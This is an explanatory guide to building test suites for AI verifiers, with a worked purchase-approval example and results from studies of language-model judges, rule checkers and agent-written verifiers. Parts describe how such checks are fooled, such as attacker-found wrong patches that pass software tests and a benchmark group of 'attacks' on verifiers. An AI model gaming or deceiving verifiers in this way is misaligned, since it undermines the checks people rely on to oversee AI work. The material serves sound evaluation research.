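# Testing AI verifiers: how to build and run test suites for systems that check decisions

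## What does an AI verifier decide, and how can it be wrong?

An AI verifier is a system that reads a decision and the evidence behind it, then judges whether the decision meets stated requirements. The decision may come from a person, ordinary software or an AI agent, which is a language model that takes actions through software tools. Verifiers already check financial figures, program code and changes to computer networks, and developers of language models use them during training to decide which answers to reward. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria that compares corporate loan applications with the bank's lending policy, one rule at a time.

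A control is a requirement or safeguard that the verifier must check. A gap is a decision's actual failure to meet a control. The verifier can wrongly pass a decision that has a gap, or object to one that has none. To test the verifier, testers give it decisions whose correct verdicts they already know and count both kinds of mistake. A clean case is a test case that meets every control, so the verifier should pass it.

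### Keeping the verifier apart from the decision-maker

A verifier adds little if the system that made the decision can also certify it. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) describes EvidenceNet, a system that separates the two roles. Its agents plan and propose changes to a network but cannot mark their own work complete. A separate layer collects fresh readings from the routers and closes the job only when fixed checks and a language-model verifier agree. The researchers replayed 45 recorded jobs, 32 of which had produced the intended network state. EvidenceNet confirmed all 32 and rejected the 13 failures, while a baseline with only the record of executed commands could confirm none of the 32.

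*PolicyGuard* (2026) separates the roles earlier, before the agent acts. Each time an agent is about to change data, a second model call goes through the policy, marks each requirement as met or not met, and passes or blocks the action. In the main set-up, the second model comes from the same vendor and tier as the agent. Even in separate roles, the two models may make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites one in which nine leading model judges were wrong on the same cases so often that their nine votes were worth about two independent votes.

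### Rules, tests, judges and mixtures

The simplest verifier is a set of fixed rules. A program applies a condition to particular fields or, if it checks answers, extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. *SOCpilot* (2026), which checks plans for responding to security incidents, uses a rule engine because the engine always gives the same verdict on the same input and an auditor can trace how it reached that verdict.

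Executable tests run something and inspect the result, as a programmer's unit tests do when they run code and look at its output. *Anchor* (2026) also uses executable tests, which query a business system after an agent has worked in it. They check, for example, that purchases stay within each supplier's maximum quantity and that nobody has split one purchase into several.

A language-model judge receives the requirement, the decision and the evidence as text, and returns a verdict, usually with a justification. Voboril's loan checker, for example, gives the model each of its 36 rules separately for every application.

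Many working systems combine fixed code with a language model. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a strict script rejected a correct formula because of the formatting around it, while a language model gave credit for partly correct sets of solutions. Each could offset the other's weakness, which is the usual argument for combining them. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking financial answers that strictly divides the work. A language model extracts the figures and supporting quotations, fixed code discards any quotation that does not occur in the source, and rules then determine the verdict. The model can still attach the wrong year or unit to a genuine figure, so this design reduces the opportunities for model error but does not eliminate them.

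### A purchase-approval verifier

Suppose that a company uses a verifier to check its purchase approvals against 12 controls. Seven of them are enough to show the range.

| Control | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The requester may not be the approver | Request form, approval log |
| Amounts above 10,000 need two approvals | Order total, approval log |
| The supplier is on the approved list on the order date | Supplier register |
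| The price matches the quote | Quote, order lines |
| One need goes into one order | Other recent orders to the supplier |
| Purchases stay within the supplier's maximum quantity | Order history, supplier terms |
| The request gives an adequate business reason | Free text of the request |

Dana requests 20 monitors at 640 each, a total of 12,800, from a listed supplier. She attaches the quote and explains that a new team starts next month. Omar and Priya both approve before the order goes out. This decision is compliant. A second version is the same except that the log contains only Omar's approval. Because the total is above 10,000, Priya's missing approval is a gap.

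The verifier receives the form, the log, the quote, the order history, the supplier's terms, an extract from the supplier register and the text of the controls. It has no record of an approval that Priya gave in the corridor, and it cannot tell that the register is a month out of date unless another document shows this. Such limits can change the verdict. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked model judges whether an answer cited a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. Given the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the researchers added a line from an incomplete amendment record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force, it caught only one, and GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine. The judges still had the information on both standards. An outdated supplier register might mislead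 the verifier in the same way.

### The verdict against the truth

Setting the verdict against the true state of the decision gives four outcomes.

| | Verifier flags it | Verifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision has a gap** | Detected gap | Missed gap |
| **Decision is clean** | False alarm | Correct pass |

A missed gap is a failure that the verifier lets through, and a false alarm is a flag on a clean case. Two rates follow, one from each row:

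- Detection rate = detected gaps ÷ all cases with a gap
- False alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all clean cases

If the purchase verifier flags 45 of the 50 orders that have a gap and 10 of the 200 clean orders, its detection rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 5%. Neither rate means much alone, since a verifier that flags every order detects 100% of the gaps.

Papers use "positive" in opposite senses. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026), which tests whether models can find errors in company accounts, uses "positive" for a case that contains an error, so a "false positive" is a false alarm. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests verifiers that AI agents write, uses "positive" for a valid solution. Gupta and Joshi likewise use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, which is a missed gap. The figures below follow the two definitions above, whatever terms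 the source used. A wrong answer counts as a gap, and a right answer counts as a clean case.

### Outcomes outside the table

Real verifiers sometimes return a result other than pass or flag. Voboril's checker gives each rule one of five outcomes: compliant, non-compliant, policy exception (a permitted deviation that staff must document), missing information, or manual review required. Of 396 rule checks on 11 loan applications, 25 ended in missing information and two in manual review. Most of the missing information was in documents that the checker could not open.

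Abstentions of this kind can change the score a great deal. Guan and colleagues ran FinVerify on 357 answers from financial agents, 190 of them wrong. It rejected 135 of the wrong answers and 65 of the 167 right ones, a detection rate of 71% and a false alarm rate of 39%. It also abstained 67 times. If every abstention goes to a human reviewer and counts as a flag, the detection rate rises to 89% and the false alarm rate to 59%. Both pairs of rates are accurate, but they describe different ways of using the system, and readers can't tell which pair applies if the test result omits the abstentions.

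Then there are crashes, time-outs and replies that no program can parse. Researchers count these in incompatible ways:

- Yin and colleagues keep the case in the total and give no credit for it.
- Shah and colleagues score an unreadable reply as a miss if the answer was wrong and as a false alarm if it was right.
- *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) treats it as no flag, because a monitor that produced no verdict would stop nothing.
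- Panda left a whole run out of the main comparison after 40 of its 108 calls failed.

Suppose the purchase verifier checks 100 orders with a gap, flags 80, passes 10 and crashes on 10. Its detection rate is 80%, or 89% if the testers exclude the crashes. It is sensible to score each crash by what the company does with the order in practice. A crash is a missed gap if the order goes through, and closer to an abstention if the order waits for a person. Some failures are harder to spot because a verifier may respond to an internal error by returning a rejection, which looks like a verdict.

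A verdict can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose the verifier flags Dana's second order for a missing quote, when the quote is attached and Priya's approval is missing. This counts as a detected gap in the table above, but a reviewer who opens the file will find the quote, dismiss the flag and release the order. Shah and colleagues guard against this by counting a catch only when the judge names the outdated document and gives its replacement as the reason. Panda's rule-based checker identified the correct line of the accounts for only 62.6% of the errors it detected. Voboril reports nearly the reverse problem, in which the model correctly recognised a policy exception on a loan but marked the rule compliant because the application had already disclosed the exception.

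### Which way each kind tends to err

Gupta and Joshi's survey has the broadest evidence on which way verifiers err. It covers verifiers that score language models' answers during training, mostly in mathematics and code, so its figures suggest how a policy checker might behave but can't replace testing one directly.

When rule-based answer checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but their average false alarm rates ran from 7% to 14%. On general science questions, the rates ran from 42% to 65%. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and these were usually rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found a false alarm rate of 22% on one hard dataset, and more false alarms when stronger models wrote the answers.

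Rules that cover too little can also miss errors. Panda planted errors in company accounts, so that the right verdict was certain, and ran a checker with 15 accounting rules. The checker raised no false alarms but missed 47% of the errors, because those errors broke relationships that the rules didn't cover. With 30 rules, it caught every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts, because some of the added rules assumed details that the simplified accounts left out.

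Executable tests tend to accept wrong work. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80-fold, models' measured success fell by as much as 19% to 29%. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch known to be wrong that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. Tests written by language models can also reject correct work. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution. Yin and colleagues found a similar tendency in verifiers from 19 models, which detected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but failed to accept 30% to 79% of valid ones. Human-built suites can have the same problem. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) cites a 2024 OpenAI review in which annotators marked 61.1% of sampled SWE-bench tasks as having tests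 that may reject valid solutions.

Language-model judges tend to err towards accepting. On one set of mathematics problems in the survey, a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues showed two model verifiers 24 evidence files, each with a visible defect such as an outdated snapshot, and both verifiers passed all 24. A rule checker caught every defect, but the researchers had written it for exactly those defects.

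The exceptions are too large to treat as noise. Nine of the 14 complete model runs in Panda's study flagged 95% to 100% of the clean accounts, usually with sound arithmetic. GPT-4.1, for example, added up Cisco's visible current assets, got 18.2 billion dollars against a stated total of 35.0 billion, and reported an error, but the simplified statement had merely omitted some items. Panda's prompt gave the models a checklist of relationships to examine, which may have encouraged these false alarms. Voboril's loan checker also flags too often. In the FinVerify experiments, a judge running on Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 120 of the 190 wrong answers in the set described above, but rejected 333 right answers in another set, where it saw only a passage and a table.

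Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on which family it belongs to. For instance, in the purchase example, a rule that looks for two names in the approval field will wrongly flag an order whose second approval is in an attached email, and will wrongly pass an order that lists Omar twice under different spellings. The test suite therefore has to measure both kinds of error, whatever kind of verifier the company buys.

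### Why one test before launch is not enough

A test before launch covers the verifier, controls and decisions as they were that week. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that judges changed their verdicts between identical runs even with the model version fixed and the randomness setting at zero. The most consistent judge did so on 0.13% of items, and the least consistent on 5% to 10%. A provider can also update the model behind an unchanged interface. Controls change too, and Voboril notes that the bank regularly revises its lending policies. The decisions may change even if the verifier and controls stay the same. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing the answers grew stronger.

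## How do you make test cases that contain a known gap?

Testers usually take a decision that meets every control and deliberately introduce a gap. They know what they changed, so they know which verdict the verifier should return.

### Change one thing and keep the original

1. Choose a record and check that it meets every control.
2. Pick one control and change the record so that it fails this control but still passes the others.
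3. Log the field, the old value, the new value, the control that should now fail and the correct verdict.
4. Check the altered record against all the controls again.
5. Keep the original as a clean case and link it to the altered copy. The original is the copy's clean twin.

The first check matters because a record may already contain a gap that nobody has noticed. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted errors only in research papers that a major machine-learning conference had accepted. In a weaker paper, a model might find an error that was already there and lose marks for missing the planted one. *Hearsay* (2026), which studies the activity records that software keeps for AI agents, reports that 13 of 28 unaltered records from one agent program were missing actions the agent had taken.

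Dana's order for 20 monitors at 640 each, which Omar and Priya both approved, meets the control "amounts above 10,000 need two approvals". Only some changes to this case produce a usable planted gap.

| Change to Dana's order | Effect | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Delete Priya's approval | Only the two-approvals control fails | Planted gap |
| Replace Priya's approval with a second one from Omar | Only the two-approvals control fails, but the log still has two entries | Harder planted gap |
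| Replace Priya's approval with one from Dana | Dana now approves her own request, which breaks another control | Discard, or use it to test the other control |
| Delete Priya's approval and cut the order to 15 monitors | The total falls to 9,600, so one approval is enough | Clean case |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) had to guard against it when they planted violations of business guidelines in customer-service conversations for *CompliBench*. For example, if the rule is to offer at most three options, an agent that offers only two has changed its behaviour without breaking the rule.

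One change to the decision may require edits to several documents. Suppose testers start with a compliant order for 15 monitors, with one approval, and raise the quantity to 16. The total becomes 10,240, and the order now needs a second approval. The new quantity and total must appear on both the request form and the order lines. Otherwise, the verifier may flag the mismatch and never check the approvals.

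If an AI agent makes the decisions, testers can alter its instructions so that it produces the gap. Yang and colleagues did this in 318 simulated conversations by replacing some of the agent's guidelines with incompatible ones. An agent may ignore an altered guideline, so they had several models check each reply and regenerated any that didn't follow the altered guidelines.

For some controls, a program can confirm that the change created the intended gap. In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in parts of Java projects that existing tests already ran. They then reran the relevant test and kept a bug only if the test exposed it. For Dana's order, a short script would confirm the gap by counting the different approvers.

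### What the clean twin adds

Twins, an original order and its altered copy, differ only in the gap, so if the verifier flags the copy and passes the original, the gap is the likely reason. The result could also come from random variation between runs, which repeated runs can reveal. Suppose testers instead collect 50 bad orders from one department and 50 good ones from another. The bad orders may be longer or older, or come on a different form, and a verifier that reacts to any of these differences could score well without checking any approvals.

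*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) used 114 such pairs to test 12 language models that review the code for computer chips. Each pair had one specification, one correct piece of code and one buggy piece. The models saw one piece at a time. GPT-4.1 flagged 98% of the buggy pieces and Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 96%. But GPT-4.1 also flagged 59% of the correct pieces, while Haiku flagged only 2%. As a result, GPT-4.1 judged both pieces correctly in only 40% of the pairs, compared with 95% for Haiku.

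The verifier should see only one twin at a time, because in real use it won't have a correct copy to compare with the decision. When Mahmud showed models both twins and asked which was correct, most became more accurate, but some weaker ones tended to choose whichever came first. Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer on 20 of the 114 pairs when the order changed.

Twins also help testers discount flags unrelated to the planted gap. *Hearsay* counts a detection only if a check reports something on the altered record that it did not report on the original. By this measure, one of its checks caught 47 of 87 alterations. In the purchase example, flagging Dana's business reason in both versions does not count as detecting Priya's missing approval.

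### Planted errors in company accounts

Panda applied this method to the annual accounts of large American companies. The study started with 50 companies and kept 43, after excluding those with non-standard reporting or missing figures. Panda calculated some absent totals from the other figures, so that the relationships to be broken held exactly in the clean accounts. A program then planted one error at a time, of four types:

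- **Arithmetic:** a figure changes so that the parts no longer add up to their total.
- **Links between statements:** net income on the income statement no longer matches net income on the cash flow statement, for example.
- **Links between years:** last year's closing balance no longer matches this year's opening balance.
- **Size:** a figure changes by a set percentage, to test how small an error the verifier can detect.

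For the first three types, the program changed the chosen figure by 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, which gave six versions of each error. It chose at random whether to raise or lower the figure, so that a model could not learn to expect errors in one direction. It also logged the error type, the line, the original and altered values, and the size of the change. Panda then confirmed that exactly one line had changed in every altered set of accounts.

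This produced 1,942 altered sets of accounts and only 43 clean ones, so a verifier that flagged everything would have been right 98% of the time. For the main comparison, Panda therefore used all 43 clean sets and 62 altered ones, chosen to cover the different types and sizes of error.

Of the nine model runs that flagged almost all the clean accounts, seven flagged every set of accounts they were given, clean or altered. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged all 62 altered sets and none of the clean ones. GPT-4.1 also flagged all 62, but it wrongly flagged 41 of the 43 clean sets too. If Panda had used only altered accounts, the two models would both have scored 100%.

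Claude's perfect score was partly due to how Panda had planted the errors. A 0.5% increase turns 532 million into 534.66 million, which stands out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. Claude cited the odd decimals in some of its explanations. When Panda rounded the planted figures, as in real filings, Claude's detection rate fell from 100% to 79%, or 49 of the 62 errors. It still raised no false alarms. Qwen 3 235B fell from 94% to 84%, while Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 66%.

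The model may not have been at fault for some of the fall. It was instructed to ignore differences of up to one rounding unit, and the smallest planted errors were about that size. After rounding, a few may no longer have been errors the model was supposed to flag. Testers who reformat a case after planting a gap should check that the control still fails.

Panda does not present these results as a ranking of models. Only three models were given the rounded accounts, and the main comparison used one prompt. Two newer Claude models flagged every clean set, so the good result doesn't extend to other models from the same company.

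### The verifier has to be able to see the gap

In 119 of Panda's altered sets, the program had changed a figure that did not appear in the accounts shown to the model. The model saw the same text as in the clean version, so it could not detect the error. Panda changed the correct answer for these cases to "not enough information" and excluded them from the detection rate. Three of them had been in the original test sample of 108, so the final comparison has 105.

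The same thing could easily happen with Dana's order. Suppose Omar's approval is on page one of the log and Priya's was on page two. The testers delete Priya's approval but give the verifier only page one. The verifier gets the same page, with one name on it, whether or not Priya's approval exists. The correct result is that information is missing, and a verifier that returns it should not lose marks. To measure whether the verifier can detect the missing approval, the testers need to supply page two.

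A simple safeguard is to compare the exact inputs the verifier receives for each twin. If the inputs are identical, the pair cannot measure detection. Yang and colleagues similarly required each planted violation to change something a reader could see in the conversation, such as which details the agent asked for.

Where evidence came from can matter as much as its content. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues supplied network readings from the wrong router, substituted another record, or kept readings that had gone out of date. A judge that assessed only the content of the readings accepted all 27 cases, while fixed checks on the source and age of each record rejected them all. The judge failed because its task didn't include checking the source or age of the readings. A better model would fail too unless it had the source and date to check.

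### A small test with a stark result

Zhang and colleagues made 24 defective evidence files by altering four copies of each of six clean files, which came from six network tasks. One copy had an outdated snapshot, and another had output from a command that was not on the approved list. A third contained a reading that a later reading contradicted, and the fourth presented a monitoring summary as raw output from a device. All 24 files passed the system's existing fixed checks, which did not cover these defects, and both model verifiers in the study also passed them.

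GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark each judged all 30 files three times. The researchers hid the labels, gave the files neutral names, shuffled them and made a separate call for every verdict. Both models accepted every file all three times, the altered ones as well as the six clean ones. Only the narrow rule checker, which the researchers had finalized before the test, accepted the clean files and rejected the altered ones.

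Both models would have looked perfect if tested only on the clean files. The altered copies showed that neither model was distinguishing sound evidence from defective evidence at all.

In this study, the two model verifiers, with the instructions they had, failed to reject four defects that simple rules could identify. The study is too small to estimate how often model verifiers miss defects in general, because its 180 model verdicts come from only six network tasks, four kinds of defect and two models from one company. The repeated runs make chance an unlikely explanation for the result, but they don't add new cases.

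Zhang and colleagues conclude that fixed rules should handle any defect that people can define precisely, and they call the benefit of their model verifier unproven. The company could apply this to its own controls. A program can remove an approval from a test order and confirm that it is missing, so it can probably also check live orders for two approvers. A language model is more useful for controls such as "the request gives an adequate business reason", but gaps in these controls are also the hardest to plant. If the testers replace Dana's explanation with "needed for work", someone still has to decide whether that is inadequate.

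### Planted gaps or real incidents

You can also collect gaps that really happened, from audits, complaints and incident reports, so there is no doubt that such gaps can occur. But the records are often too vague to establish the correct verdict. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started with 6,018 papers withdrawn because of critical errors, but some of the withdrawal notes mentioned only "some mistakes". A language model judged that only 2,190 of the notes stated the error clearly, and the final collection had 1,225 cases.

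Real records may also contain gaps that nobody wrote down, which makes it hard to score a verifier that finds one. An incident file covers only what somebody noticed, so if every reviewer at the company overlooks split orders, the file won't include any.

Planting gaps is usually cheaper as well. Qi and colleagues built 1,300 cases for about 16,500 dollars, or about 13 dollars each, without designing each bug by hand. Yang and colleagues call expert labelling of real conversations prohibitively expensive, and privacy rules often limit access to those conversations.

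The main worry about planted gaps is that they may be easier to find than real ones. Mahmud tested this on 42 chip designs. Each had a planted bug, made by changing a single operator, and a real one from a language model's failed attempt to write the code. Across the 12 models, reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted bugs (98% detected) and 28 of 504 real ones (94% detected). The false alarm rate hardly changed, as expected, because the correct code was the same. Mahmud suggests that planted bugs are easier to find because they change one visible symbol, whereas a model's own mistake is part of code it wrote to look right.

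Planted gaps aren't always easier than natural ones, though. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models repair programs, reports that models scored higher on an existing collection of natural bugs than on its own planted ones, because the natural bugs were individually simpler. The main pattern in its results appeared with both kinds. Older evidence also supports planting. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites several studies of ordinary software in which tests that caught planted faults also tended to catch real ones.

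The same paper notes that real faults in machine-learning systems often come several at a time, while tools that plant faults usually plant one. Panda has a similar concern about accounts, where someone who inflates revenue may also adjust the costs to keep the profit margin plausible. In the purchase example, an employee who splits an order to avoid a second approval might write a different reason for each half. Cases with a single gap show most clearly what the verifier missed, so it makes sense to start with them and add some combined cases later.

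Planted gaps may also carry a recognisable mark, as Panda's decimals did. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine-learning code, rates each bug's realism from one to five. Bugs rated one are obvious sabotage with invented comments to justify them, while bugs rated five look like honest mistakes. A purchase order with "Test User" as its approver would rate a one. A deleted approval that leaves a missing number in the log is less obvious, but it could still show that the gap was planted.

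One way to check whether planted gaps show signs of editing is to mix them with real ones, hide where each came from and ask people or models to tell them apart. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* ran such a test and found no evidence that programmers with more than five years' experience could reliably tell the difference. Qi and colleagues report that two models also found it difficult. It helps to include a few crudely edited cases, because if judges miss even those, their failure to spot the other planted gaps shows little. Testers can also pass the edited case and its clean copy through the same export software, so that any traces of editing appear in both.

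Making planted gaps harder creates another problem, because the test no longer measures what share of ordinary errors a verifier would find. Xi and colleagues discarded errors that a model could find again after writing them. After all the filters for validity and difficulty, only 39% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 7% of GPT 5's remained. In a human check of 59 errors from each model, 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT 5's were genuine. In the final test on this deliberately difficult set, the best model found 39% of the errors when it could name up to ten suspect passages.

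Yang and colleagues went further and kept a planted violation only if a model judge missed it. This filter may have let through some changes that broke no rule, since a judge also reports no violation when it correctly passes a compliant reply. Such filters are useful for comparing strong verifiers, but the company would also need an unfiltered set.

The company can use both planted and real gaps, because real incidents can have clean twins too. If auditors find an order with only one of its two approvals, the testers can add the missing approval to make a compliant copy. Most of Mahmud's pairs are built similarly, from a real bug and a reference solution. With even a few dozen real pairs, the company could compare the verifier's results on real and planted gaps. If the verifier catches 95% of the planted gaps but only 70% of the real ones, the planted gaps are probably too easy or the wrong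 kind.

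## Does the verifier accept every legitimate way to comply?

A clean twin usually complies in the standard way. Dana's order for 20 monitors, for example, has two approvals in the log, one from Omar and one from Priya. A verifier that only counts log entries would pass this order and flag the copy without Priya's approval. The testers would conclude that it checks approvals properly, even though it would wrongly flag an order that somebody had approved by email.

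Yin and colleagues found this kind of fault in a verifier written by an agent running on Qwen3.7 Plus. The verifier checked requests to a DNA-analysis tool with one optional setting, the type of mutation, which defaulted to insertion. When a request omitted the setting, the verifier treated it as blank and rejected the request. It passed the reference solution, which specified every setting, but rejected four of the nine valid solutions in the test because they relied on the default. If the reference solution had been the only clean case, the suite would have recorded no false alarms.

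To find such faults, the suite needs valid variants, which are clean cases that comply in a different form or by a different route.

### Three variants of one purchase control

Each of these versions of Dana's order meets the control "amounts above 10,000 need two approvals".

| Valid variant | Why it complies | Verifier fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| The log has a single line, "Approved by Priya and Omar" | The same two people approved the same order | Counting log entries |
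| Omar approves in the log and Priya by email, which the purchasing policy allows, and the file includes her email | Both approvals are on file | Looking only in the log |
| Omar, Priya and Lena all approve | Two approvals are the minimum | Requiring exactly two |

The email variant is clean only because the policy allows approval by email. If the policy forbade it, the same file would contain a gap. If the policy didn't mention email, the testers couldn't label the case until the company decided whether to allow it.

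Each variant also needs a matching case in the same form with a planted gap. For the email variant, Priya's message could ask for a cheaper quote instead of approving the order. Without that case, a verifier that treats any email from Priya as an approval would score as well as one that reads the message.

Testers can find more variants by listing everything the verifier might require, such as the place, wording, format or number of the approvals, and checking whether the control requires it too. Yin and colleagues suggest tracing every condition in a verifier back to the task's instructions, though they have not tested how well this works.

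Some benchmarks already check whether their verifiers accept alternative solutions. *EngiWorld* (2026), which tests agents on professional engineering software, requires its verifiers to accept alternative solutions where a task has several. In its audit, they accepted all 80 solutions made with an alternative solver and all five alternative designs. For *AInsteinBench* (2025), a benchmark of repairs to scientific software, experts review the tests and remove any that require the repair to be written in one particular way. For example, a test that sets too strict a limit on the number of iterations can reject a valid repair.

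### VerifierBench's four groups of cases

Yin and colleagues built the largest of these tests, VerifierBench. An agent receives a task's instructions and environment, then writes a verifier, a program that judges other agents' solutions. Of the 222 tasks, 95 concern calls to software tools, 80 concern an agent's interactions with a system or the resulting state, and 47 concern changes to program code. The researchers ran each verifier on cases its author had not seen. There were 4,993 cases in all, and the researchers had audited their labels.

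| Group | Cases | Content | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 222 | The designated solution to each task | Pass |
| Valid variants | 1,344 | 840 changes of presentation and 504 alternative implementations or routes | Pass |
| Ordinary errors | 2,629 | Unfinished, partial or nearly correct work, and work that breaks something else | Flag |
| Attacks | 798 | Attempts to trick or interfere with the verifier | Flag |

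All 19 models wrote verifiers that rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones. Depending on the model, the verifiers failed to accept 30% to 79% of valid solutions, either because they rejected them or because they gave no usable verdict. Kimi K3's verifiers accepted 1,069 of the 1,566 valid cases, rejected 354 and gave no usable verdict on 143. For every model, rejections of valid solutions outnumbered missing verdicts.

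On average, the verifiers accepted 79% of valid solutions for tool calls, but only 40% for program code and 28% for interactions and system states. They rejected 85% to 91% of invalid solutions for all three types of task. The tasks came from different benchmarks, so their type may not be the only reason acceptance rates differed.

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score. Its verifiers accepted 68% of the solutions that differed only in presentation and 57% of those that used a different approach. But they also accepted only 69% of the reference solutions, so unfamiliar variants cannot explain most of the failures.

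"All-reject" verifiers, which rejected every case for their task, valid or not, produced 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections in the records analysed for nine models. An all-reject verifier also has a detection rate of 100% on its task, which raises the model's average detection rate. In a separate set of GPT-6 Astra runs, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything, depending on the settings.

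One complete clean case would have exposed any of these. Valid variants matter most for verifiers that accept some valid solutions and reject others, and each set of 222 had only 16 to 23 of those. The company should therefore run an ordinary clean order first and add variants once it passes. If the purchase verifier is already in use, somebody would probably have noticed it rejecting every order, so its remaining false alarms are more likely to involve unusual orders.

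How much harm a wrong rejection does depends on the verifier's job. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) argues that, when a verifier supplies rewards for training a model, rejecting good work may slow learning but does not reward failure the way accepting bad work can. The paper did not measure either effect. At the company, each wrong rejection delays an order and takes up a reviewer's time, and reviewers who see many may start to dismiss real gaps.

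### A permitted query that was missing from a list

In one VerifierBench task, an agent in a simulated bank must submit a customer's card application and record a reason for closure. The agent may look up the customer's past disputes without changing any data.

GPT-6 Astra, working in the coding tool Claude Code, wrote a verifier for this task. To catch unrelated changes to the bank's records, it made the verifier reject any operation that used a tool outside a permitted list. The list left out the dispute lookup, which all nine valid cases included, so the verifier rejected all nine as containing an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" (a change to the data). The verifier never ran the solutions to see what they did.

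The agent had tried to test its verifier on a solution it had written. That solution did not use the dispute lookup, so it could not have revealed the omission. The test also failed, because the agent had used up its allowance of runs and the verifier could not replay the solution. The agent submitted the verifier and acknowledged that it had not finished testing it on valid work.

The list was meant to block changes, but the verifier blocked everything not on it, including harmless reads. A purchase verifier with a list of permitted log events could make the same mistake by flagging Dana's order because Omar opened the supplier's record before approving.

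Yin and colleagues traced similar faults in 16 verifiers, covering 12 tasks. Eight had passed the agent's own tests because every valid solution in those tests happened to satisfy the faulty condition. Adding more tests of the same kind would not have helped, nor would adding invalid solutions, since a faulty condition can reject those too and make the verifier look right. The other eight had never accepted a complete valid solution. The researchers chose these 16 verifiers for having failed, so these counts don't measure how common each fault is.

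A verifier can drop an unnecessary condition without missing more invalid work. For one repair to the web framework Django, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier that rejected any change to files with a particular name, including ordinary source files. It rejected all four valid repairs. In another run, the same model wrote a verifier that protected the test files but allowed normal source changes, and it accepted all four. Both verifiers rejected all ten invalid repairs.

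### Changes that should alter a verdict and changes that should not

Testers can produce many variants by changing an existing case in a known way, then compare the verdicts before and after. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) discusses 191 relations between a change to a language model's input and the expected effect on its output. For example, paraphrasing the input should leave the output the same. The paper warns that a change may accidentally alter the meaning. If a tester paraphrases "Priya approved the order" as "Priya had no objection to the order", it is no longer clear that she approved it.

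Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present free software from the research organisation RAND that generates these tests for language-model judges. It makes several kinds of change:

- A label flip rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the rules or reverses the correct verdict. The judge should change its verdict.
- A layout change adds or removes blank lines, spaces or indentation. The verdict should stay the same.
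- A paraphrase changes the wording, and a length change makes the answer longer or shorter with the same content. The verdict should stay the same here too.

The software also sends judges exact duplicates, to see how much their verdicts vary when nothing has changed.

The researchers tested four judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse that threatens public safety, the judges gave the correct new verdict on only 30% to 70% of the flipped answers. They did better with layout changes, averaging 73% to 83% across three tests. On a set of school essays, which they scored from one to six, they averaged only 35% to 53% after layout changes. But they averaged 38% on exact duplicates of the same essays, so the layout changes may have had little to do with the low scores.

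For tests of AI agents, one model plans edits to the record of an agent's actions and another makes them, so that the record either breaks the rules or complies with them. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each flagged 14 of the 16 records edited to break the rules, while Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 11. Of the 16 records edited to comply, Gemini wrongly flagged four and the other models wrongly flagged one each. Humans still need to check the edits. Reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 rule-breaking records, partly because the editing model's safety training interfered with the edits, but only two of the compliant ones.

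These samples are very small. The agent benchmark had 16 items for each test and the other three had ten, so one item can move a score by six or ten percentage points. Some published percentages for one benchmark, such as 53.3%, cannot come from one verdict on each of ten items. Tests of this size can show that a judge sometimes fails on a particular kind of change and give testers examples to inspect, but they can't establish how often it would fail in general or which judge is best. On detection, for example, only three records separate Claude Opus 4.5 from the other judges.

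### Changing the control and keeping the case

Testers can also keep the order unchanged and change the text of the control. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) did this with policies for judging whether an AI agent had behaved safely. Some rewrites kept the meaning, for example by moving an exception to the front, and three people checked that the old and new versions were equivalent. Other rewrites replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

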